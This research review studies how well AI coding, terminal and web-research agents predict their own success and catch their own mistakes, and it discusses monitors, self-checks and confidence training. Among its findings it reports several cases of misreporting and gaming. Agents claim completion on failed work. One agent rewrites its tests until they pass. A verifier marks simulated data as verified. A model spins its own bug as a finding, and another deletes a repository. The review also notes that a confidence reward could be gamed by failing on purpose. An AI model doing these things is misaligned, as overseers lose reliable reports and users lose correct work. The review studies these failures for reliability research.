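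In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) measured how well these messages predict success for the newest coding agents. Nine models worked through chains of large programming requests, each with a budget of two to four hours, and hidden tests checked the work on every request. The agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming on 73% of the requests they had fulfilled and 52% of those they had failed. Treating the presence or absence of such a report as a yes-or-no forecast of success gives an AUROC of about 0.6, similar to the better estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. Of the requests reported complete without qualification, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of all requests.

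Models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its requests, but only 26% of those it reported as complete without reservation. For Claude Fable 5.1, the corresponding rates were 51% and 38%. Grok 4.7 failed 86% of its requests overall and 82% of those it reported as complete, so a user could learn almost nothing from its reports.

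## Whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

An agent has no reason to lower its estimate because of a mistake it hasn't noticed. In the run with the renamed account, the agent believed it had sent its question to Alex Turner. During the 81 turns it spent waiting, its real chance of success was close to zero, but nothing it believed would have led it to say so.

A simple model shows how much this limits a forecast. Suppose an agent states low confidence if it has noticed a mistake and high confidence otherwise. If it notices a mistake in a share d of its failing runs and a share f of its successful ones, its AUROC is

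(1 + d − f) / 2.

An agent that noticed a mistake in one in seven of its failing runs and none of its successful runs would score 0.57, which is typical of the forecasts for coding patches in the previous section. To score 0.8, it would have to notice a mistake in at least 60% of its failing runs.

Self-checking can save a run only if the run produces evidence of the mistake, such as a failed test or a web page that contradicts the agent's answer. The agent then has to recognise the mistake from that evidence and remove its effects, including any later work that depends on it. An agent can make a good forecast without repairing the mistake, because if it knows it is stuck, it can report a low chance of success.

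### Evidence that agents ignore

Wang and colleagues, who used the renamed-account run as their example, examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. They checked whether evidence of a mistake appeared, whether the agents noticed the mistake, and whether they repaired it. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against that fault, and what the agents did about it.

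In the Who&When runs, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the mistaken belief or action appeared before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Agents therefore failed to act on the evidence in 88% of the runs where it appeared. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

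Agents retried or changed their plan in 34 runs, but none of these responses fully removed the fault. Usually, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the mistake, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The study found no successful repairs almost entirely because Claude recorded only faults that contributed to the failure, which excluded any fault the agents had fully repaired. Agents did repair some mistakes in these runs. In 11 of the runs, Claude placed the fault later than the mistake people had marked as decisive, usually because the agents had corrected that mistake and then failed for another reason.

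A sample of failed runs can't show how often agents recover from mistakes. Suppose agents make one serious mistake in each of 100 runs, repair 60 of the mistakes and miss 40. A sample of only the failed runs would contain 40 mistakes, all of them missed. If the agents had repaired 5 or 95 of the mistakes instead, the sample would contain 95 or 5 mistakes, but the agents would still have missed all of them.

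The annotations also need checking, because people have not yet reviewed a sample and the step Claude chose was within one step of the human label in only 59% of the Who&When runs. Some failures had little to do with the agents' judgement. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs on hand-built systems, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge.

### Counting the runs that recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* avoids this selection problem by including runs that succeeded. Human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs on software, command-line and science tasks. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

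Language-model judges then read each agent's reasoning after its first mistake in a run. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never acknowledged that it had gone wrong. When an agent did notice, an error message had usually alerted it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven, which is the rate used in the calculation above.

In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step was correct in itself, so even a perfect judge of single steps would not have flagged it.

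The 30.5% is the rate of success after a mistake, and some of those mistakes may have needed no repair. The annotators were supposed to mark only steps that led away from any solution, but this is hard to judge. In a study by Shen and colleagues, for example, most of the first mistakes that models marked had not lowered the chance of success.

### The same error in different places

Research on self-correction began with single answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues concluded that models were poor at correcting their reasoning without outside feedback. Models can seem better at it when experimenters use the right answers to guide the corrections, but those answers aren't available in ordinary use. In a 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still count this finding among the field's important negative results.

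A model that leaves an error in place may be unable to produce the right answer, or it may be able to but fail to check its work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by planting the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message. In one example, the error is answering 3 when asked what 1 + 1 equals. The model ended its turn without comment when the error was in its own reply, but explained that the answer was 2 when the same words were in the user's message.

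Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 28% has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for the 14 open models in the experiment, none of which had training in step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%, so they often had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which for ordinary chat models rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Training data for reasoning models contain far more corrections.

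Tests with planted errors overstate how much it helps to show a model its own work as if it were someone else's, because planted errors are often ones the model would never have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting an agent's work this way may therefore expose some careless slips, but the agent will still miss most of its own errors.

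Models' numerical ratings of their work also depend on where the work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate them from 0 to 10. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when a model saw the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Rating a patch in the conversation where it was written raised scores most for incorrect patches, which worsened both ranking and calibration. Explicitly telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect, and letting it reason more did not consistently improve its ratings.

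An AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers achieved, so these patches must have been much easier to judge. Those reviewers also started in a fresh conversation and were still badly overconfident. A new conversation removes one source of bias, but it gives the model no new evidence about whether the patch works.

### Agents that test their own work

Most agents can get such evidence by running what they have made. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well this works for ten agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For each run, they identified the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

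The agents checked their work in 99.5% of these runs. Their checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions and wrongly flagged roughly one in ten correct ones. As yes-or-no predictions of whether the current solution was right, the checks had an AUROC of about 0.76, much higher than that of the typical estimate made by reading a patch.

A failed check was far more informative than a passed one. The solution was wrong 93% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when it reported none. These percentages imply that about 31% of first solutions were correct, so a passed check raised the chance of a correct solution to 52%, while a reported error lowered it to 7%.

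The checks were much less useful for predicting how a run would end, because agents can fix the errors they find. They repaired 49% of the errors they had correctly detected. After an error report, about 46% of runs therefore ended with a repaired solution (0.93 × 0.49), and up to another 7% had a correct solution from the start. Assuming agents did not change their solutions after a passed check, 52% of those runs succeeded. On these averages, the forecast is almost the same after a failed check as after a passed one. The repair rate ranged from 24% to 76% across the ten agents, so an error report should lower the forecast much more for some agents than for others.

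*FeatureArc* (2026) found similar weaknesses in agents that add a series of features to the same program. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. This rate was about 71% if the previous stage had succeeded and 24.5% if it had failed. In 94.9% of cases after a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

*FeatureArc* also compared attempts at the same stage of the same task, some ending with the agent's own tests passing and others with them failing. Attempts with passing tests succeeded 52.9% of the time, and those with failing tests 47.9%. The tests therefore gave the agents very little help in predicting whether a particular attempt would succeed.

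One reason agents miss their own mistakes is that the same misunderstanding can affect both the program and its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the weak tests that agents wrote for finite element programs, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a part deforms under load. Many agents tested only a few cases or checked only general properties of the result. One program passed its agent's tests but failed on a distorted mesh, an irregular version of the grid it uses for its calculations. In another case, the agent revised its tests until they passed without changing the program, which failed three of the five official checks.

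### A reviewer that gathers its own evidence

A separate reviewer may not share the agent's misunderstanding. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven recent coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2. In the designs with a separate critic, another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, started in a fresh conversation, ran its own checks on the finished work and sent its findings back to the agent. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved for the worst and best design of each kind.

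| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Self-check before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The best self-checks performed nearly as well as the critics but cost more. Designs that blocked the agent from finishing raised the total cost by about 50% to 75%, while the critics added at most 25%. Extra checking sometimes did harm. When instructed to verify its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which removed a component the task required, and it failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

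The critic was usually a different model from the agent, it had not written the work, and it collected its own evidence. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gains. The gains also measure how much the critic's findings helped agents repair their work, not how well the critic could predict failure.

Having the work checked by a reviewer that didn't write it doesn't always help. In the development tests for *Vestrum* (2026), a method for designing the software around an agent, adding one did not improve results on the hidden checks, caused a new failure and made the runs 2.1 times as expensive.

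### Preferring one's own work

An agent may also misjudge its work because it favors the kind of work it produces. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

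A model's preference for its own output can persist in a fresh conversation, because it comes from the work itself. The bias that Khullar and colleagues measured is different, since a model's rating of the same patch depended on where the patch appeared. Earlier research that they cite links self-preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they would have been likely to write. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

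Current models still misread evidence of their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra noticed the missing answers but reported them as a key finding about what the models could do.

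### Feedback that makes an estimate informative

Feedback is more useful to a forecaster the more its result would change if the agent had made a mistake. An agent that rereads its own reasoning will usually find it convincing whether or not it is correct. A test that someone else wrote from the requirements is more likely to fail when the agent has misunderstood them. Checking the result of an action can also expose a false belief. If the agent in the renamed-account run had checked who received its message, it would have found the wrong name.

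The human-annotated runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* suggest that feedback such as failing tests and error messages matters more for correcting a mistake than whether the agent says it made one. On software repairs, the agents' reasoning showed no recognition of the first mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks, which the paper attributes to this feedback. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%, because they had less feedback. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap.

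Wang and colleagues had Claude assess which controls could have caught each of the 95 failures. An independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74%, and checking the agents' beliefs against the environment could have caught 43%. Nobody has rerun the tasks with these controls to test this. Returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the restored agents would have followed the same faulty plan, instructions or stopping rule again.

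## When in a run the agent's confidence becomes informative

A web-research agent gets few of the failing tests and error messages that help a coding agent correct a mistake. If it searches in the wrong place, it just gets more web pages. Even so, its stated confidence at the end of a run predicts the result fairly well. *Last Step Matters* (Li and colleagues, August 2026) measures how early in a run the agent's confidence becomes this predictive.

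### Confidence at eleven points of a run

The study covered five open-weight models with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The agents could search Google and read web pages, using at most 80 tool calls per run. They answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese version and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each model attempted each question eight times, for a total of nearly 26,000 runs. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also calculated four measures based on token probabilities.

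The average run took 14 steps on HLE and 32 on BrowseComp. To compare runs of different lengths, Li and colleagues expressed each step's position as a percentage of the run's final length. For each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, they calculated AUROC at every 10% from 0% to 100%, leaving out runs of fewer than 11 steps. They then averaged the results across combinations.

Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the end of the run. Halfway through, none of the five signals exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at the 90% point, which is about three steps before the end of a 32-step run. Combining the signals did not help. The best way to summarise confidence over time was to take the lowest value so far, but this raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. Kimi K2.6, the largest model, had the best halfway score (0.67), but DeepSeek-V3.2, the second largest,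 had the worst (0.56).

A monitor that flagged every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point would have done hardly better than flagging runs at random, since 68% of the flagged runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs. If it had applied the same rule at the end of the run, 95% of the flagged runs would have failed, but it would have caught only 46% of the failures. The agents were also overconfident, by an average of 46 percentage points above the success rate halfway through and 34 points at the end.

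### Abandoned lines of search

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Confidence in a search is weak evidence about the final answer if the agent later drops that search. In the run that found Francis Bartels, described earlier, the agent's first three estimates were for searches it then abandoned.

The researchers searched for switches using 24 text patterns that match phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the patterns against human labels on 200 BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7. Nearly every switch the patterns found was real, but they missed about a quarter of those that people had marked. The patterns still found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of HLE runs. The average BrowseComp run contained 8.5 switches.

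The researchers then aligned the runs at their last detected switch. In the five steps before that switch, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones.

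Hard questions might cause both frequent switching and poor estimates. To check this, Li and colleagues grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight runs succeeded.

| Successful runs out of 8 | Runs with a switch | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 95% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 to 5 | 86% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6 to 8 | 64% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

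Confidence became more informative after the last switch in all three groups, so differences in difficulty can't explain the whole pattern.

### How much path switching explains

The comparison depends on knowing which switch was the last, and nobody knows that during a run. An average BrowseComp run has 8.5 switches, so a monitor that treated each new switch as the last would be right about one time in ten. Steps after the last switch also come late in the run, so confidence might become more informative there because the agent has gathered more evidence, whether or not it ever changed direction.

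A rough calculation shows how much switching the explanation requires. Suppose that in a share s of runs, a switch after the halfway point removes all connection between halfway confidence and the result. Suppose also that halfway confidence in the other runs is already as informative as final confidence, with an AUROC of A, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. The halfway AUROC over all runs is then

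0.5 + (1 − s) × (A − 0.5).

The AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.60 only if s is about 71%. This is possible on BrowseComp, where 87% of runs contain a switch, but not on HLE if only 37% do. GLM-4.7's final AUROC was at least 0.78 on every research benchmark, so if the 37% figure is right, its halfway AUROC on HLE should have been at least 0.68. Its AUROC during runs on the research tasks was only 0.56 to 0.62. The true share of HLE runs with a switch is probably above 37%, because the patterns miss some switches and the AUROC figures leave out the shortest runs. But switching alone still seems unlikely to explain the weak signal on HLE.

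Another possible cause is that the agent has no answer to assess until late in the run. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, notes that BrowseComp answers are typically short and easy to verify but difficult to find. An agent that is still looking for a name must guess whether it will find one. Once it has a candidate, it can check that name against each clue in the question. This would produce a late jump in AUROC even if the agent never switched. Researchers could separate the two explanations by aligning runs at the step where the agent first mentions its final answer, or by testing whether halfway confidence is much more informative in runs without switches.

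The wording of the question may also have contributed. In the main experiment, the agent estimated how likely its current step was to turn up relevant information, which is not a forecast of the run's result. Li and colleagues found the same late rise when they tried two other versions with Qwen3.5-122B, but these asked how likely the agent was to reach the correct final answer *by continuing on its current path*. An agent might believe that its present search has a 20% chance of leading to the answer and that it has a 60% chance of finding the answer eventually. It should then answer 20%, although a monitor needs the 60% forecast.

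The final estimate judges a finished answer rather than forecasting one. Li and colleagues based their agent on the web research agent in *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025). That agent states how sure it is that its final answer is correct. On BrowseComp, Ou and colleagues found that answers were almost never correct when DeepSeek-V3.1 or gpt-oss-120b gave a confidence below 70%. Answers with a confidence of 90% to 94% were correct at most 53% of the time. Low final confidence is a good reason to distrust an answer, but it is available only after the agent has done all the work.

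Some evidence suggests that a monitor could outperform the agent's own confidence earlier in a run. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did better, with 0.93 against 0.81. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much stronger early signals from probes of small models' internal activations. On TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, a probe of Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. On a simulated shopping site, a probe of Qwen3-1.7B improved from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. These tasks are much simpler than BrowseComp, and both the probes and the monitor may have been partly detecting which tasks were hard.

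### Why terminal tasks look different

Li and colleagues also tested three of their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code and configuring systems, each with its own isolated environment and tests. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on these tasks with the average for the three research benchmarks.

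| Model | Tasks | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| | Terminal | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| | Terminal | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| | Terminal | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The researchers suggest that the difference arises because terminal commands have lasting effects. An agent can abandon a web search without consequences, but if it has overwritten a file or installed the wrong version of a program, it must undo the change or work with it. Its early steps limit what it can do later, so an early judgement of how the task is going should better predict the outcome.

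When terminal runs fail, they often go wrong early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. By step 7, the agent had made the error that decided the outcome in half of the runs, and by about step 12, half were past recovery. In one run, a command to enter a project's directory failed without any message. The agent built an entire website in the wrong place and got its first error message 21 steps after that command.

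That example also shows why an early mistake doesn't necessarily lower an agent's confidence. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already past recovery, it recognised at most 29% of the unrecoverable runs. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

Other results fit the lasting-effects explanation less well. Li and colleagues count it as support that agents switched paths less often on Terminal-Bench than on BrowseComp (in 50% of runs, with an average of 2.1 switches). But agents switched even less on HLE, where early confidence was weak. Agents also change files on SWE-bench Pro, yet the halfway forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected there had AUROCs of only 0.51, 0.52 and 0.64. A separate observer made those forecasts, but the agents' own estimates that Barkan and colleagues collected on SWE-bench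 Verified did not improve consistently late in the run either.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that lasting changes make confidence informative, because AUROC should then rise as the changes accumulate. On Terminal-Bench, most of the advantage was already there after 20% of the run, and AUROC rose by only 0.02 to 0.06 between then and the 70% point. It seems more likely that the agent recognises from the start which tasks are hard. Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks come from many fields and may differ visibly in difficulty, whereas BrowseComp's questions were all meant to be hard to answer.

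Differences in task difficulty can greatly affect AUROC. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) analysed runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. In 99.7% of the pairs of one successful and one failed run, the runs were on different tasks. A score based only on how often other models failed a task had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the runs reached about 0.62. Li and colleagues' AUROCs also compare runs on different tasks, so the Terminal-Bench figures don't establish that the agents could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

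### Nobody knows when a run is half finished

A monitor can't measure confidence at the halfway point of a live run, because the run's final length isn't yet known and the task alone doesn't determine it. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Step 20 may be the end of one run and a quarter of the way through another.

Comparing runs at the same percentage can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Suppose an agent starts at 100% and lowers its confidence by one point at every step, whatever happens. Halfway through a successful run of 12 steps, it will be at 94%, and halfway through a failed run of 60 steps, it will be at 70%. If failed runs are always longer, the halfway AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But a monitor watching both runs at step 6 would see 94% each time. (If confidence rose with every step instead,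 the same comparison would make it look worse than useless.)

An agent's position in a run can strongly predict success by itself. In recorded runs from three simulated environments, Hathidara found that the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, without using the agent's confidence. Hathidara therefore also compared attempts at the same task at the same step.

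Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, measured how far along a run was by the number of tokens so far, which is known during the run. They analysed 147,002 recorded coding runs and tested outside predictors, such as counts of the agent's actions and a small trained model, instead of the agent's own confidence. After 20,000 tokens, when nearly all runs were still going, these predictors did no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC about 0.50). In the largest set of runs, the agent had run a test by then in 88% of runs but had edited code in only 33%. The AUROC in that set rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000.

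Measuring at a fixed point leaves out the runs that have already finished. Only 23% of the runs in that set lasted beyond 60,000 tokens, so the 0.56 describes unusually long runs. A monitor acting at that point would also be too late to save any tokens in the other 77%.

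## Recognising a hard task and recognising a failing attempt

A forecaster can get a high AUROC just by knowing which tasks are hard, as the SWE-bench Verified results in the previous section showed. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at an easy task and one of five attempts at a hard task. Forecaster A knows these success rates but never looks at a run. Forecaster B watches the runs and makes some mistakes, but doesn't know that one task is harder.

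| Task | Result | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy | success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy | success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy | success | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Easy | failure | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hard | success | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hard | failure | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hard | failure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hard | failure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hard | failure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **AUROC, all pairs** | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
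| **AUROC, same-task pairs** | | 0.50 | 0.88 |

In 8 of the 25 pairs of a success and a failure, both attempts are at the same task. Forecaster A gives every attempt at a task the same number, so it ties all 8, but it gets 16 of the other 17 right. Forecaster B gets 6 of the 8 right and ties the other 2. Forecaster A can help someone choose which task to give the agent, but not whether to let an attempt at the hard task continue.

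The AUROC over all pairs is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × (AUROC on same-task pairs) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on different-task pairs)

Here w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is 32% in the example, but it shrinks as a benchmark adds tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found that w was about 0.07% in a set of runs with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. With w that small, going from random guessing to perfect ranking on same-task pairs would raise the overall AUROC by less than 0.001.

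### Late steps come mostly from failing runs

A second problem arises when researchers pool the estimates from every step and label each one with the final result of its run. Suppose one run succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 30. A forecaster that lowers its estimate by the same amount at every step, like the one in the previous section, scores an AUROC of 0.83, although it gives both runs the same estimate at any given step.

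Failed runs are often longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. In the 2,540 runs used in *ReCast* (2026), a paper on tracing failures to particular steps, failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2.

Part of this difference is due to task difficulty, because agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. Each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took more steps on average (44.0) than the failing ones (39.6). The second comparison is also imperfect, because the agents that succeed may simply be more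 thorough.

The rule for ending a run can also make failures longer. If a robot stops as soon as it succeeds but otherwise continues until a time limit, a clock alone can detect failures. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with a published failure detector that uses the robot's observations. On one task, the clock had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of 0.97, while the detector had 0.71. In 816 new runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 0.50, the same as guessing, to 0.965.

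### Four versions of AUROC

Hathidara uses four versions of AUROC to separate these effects:

- **Pooled** AUROC compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one. Task difficulty and position in the run can both raise it.
- **Between-task** AUROC first replaces the confidence at each step with the average for that task, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks.
- **Within-task** AUROC compares only attempts at the same task, then averages over the tasks that have both successes and failures. This removes task difficulty but not position.
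- **Depth-matched within-task** AUROC compares only steps with the same number in attempts at the same task, which removes both.

Only the last version measures run-level foresight alone. It requires several attempts at each task and can't use tasks on which every attempt had the same result. It should be near 0.5 at the first step, because all attempts at a task begin in the same situation and differ only in the agent's first action.

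### Rewarding accurate confidence

In October 2026, Hathidara tested whether training could teach an agent to predict its own success. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). At every step, it chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed.

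The training used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The main reward for confidence was based on the Brier score. If the agent states a probability c, it earns

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Since the Brier score favours honest forecasts, the average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. With a true chance of 70%, for example, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75 and stating 100% earns 0.70. A reward based on the plain difference, 1 − |c − Y|, would encourage exaggeration, because stating 70% would earn 0.58 and stating 100% would earn 0.70.

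A model could exploit the Brier reward by failing on purpose and stating zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for models that answer single questions, using a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. A calibrated model with a chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On HotpotQA questions, this reward reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, with 62.1% accuracy compared with 63.0% after ordinary training.

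Hathidara also rewards the agent for succeeding. In the live version of the training, the agent attempts each task six times, and the training strengthens or weakens each step's output according to

(Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄)

where Ȳ is the success rate of the six attempts, r is the step's reward for its confidence and r̄ is the average of those rewards.

### Gains on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs of the untrained agent, one per task, and tested it on other recorded runs. The table shows pooled AUROC.

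| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Training made the agent's confidence much more predictive. Steps in the most confident tenth belonged to successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. But the step number and the length of the output predicted success better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. When Hathidara controlled for both, the trained confidence still predicted success, so the agent had learned something besides its position in the run. The WebShop result is less certain than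 the others because its test runs included only 18 to 23 successful steps.

On ALFWorld, the untrained model's token entropy did better than even the confidence the model stated after training. Some of the information that training added to the stated confidence was therefore already available from the untrained model's token probabilities.

The form of the confidence reward made little difference to ranking. On WebShop, six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without any confidence reward. The six included the plain-difference reward, which encourages exaggeration, but exaggerated estimates can still be in the right order.

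With only one recorded run per task, these results can't show whether the agent had learned to recognise hard tasks or failing attempts.

### What the live agent learned

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own attempts at ALFWorld tasks, using four variants of the Brier reward, and tested it on 128 new tasks. The success rate stayed at about 20%.

| AUROC | Before training | After training (four variants) |
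|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Pooled, all steps | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Step number alone, all steps | 0.82 | 0.83–0.85 |

Pooled AUROC over the first three steps improved significantly with all four rewards, but the within-task scores did not clearly improve. Hathidara concludes that the agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. The agent also recognised these tasks sooner. In a test on 64 tasks, the untrained agent always chose its most likely output and stated exactly 50% at the first step of every task. After training, the agent already distinguished between tasks in its first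 estimate, before it had seen the result of any action.

The training method may favour learning which tasks are hard. If all six attempts at a task fail, the agent has no successful attempt to compare them with, and the reward pushes its confidence down at every step, including the first, which teaches it that the task is hard.

The evidence that foresight did not improve is weaker than the evidence that task recognition did. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had both successes and failures in any one test, and the direct comparisons before and after training used 7 to 13 tasks, so a moderate improvement in foresight could have gone unnoticed. Even the gain in task recognition was clearly above zero for only one of the four rewards.

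Calibration improved more than ranking. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mainly because the agent became less confident. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted longer. Always stating 5.7% would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, at best slightly better than this constant forecast.

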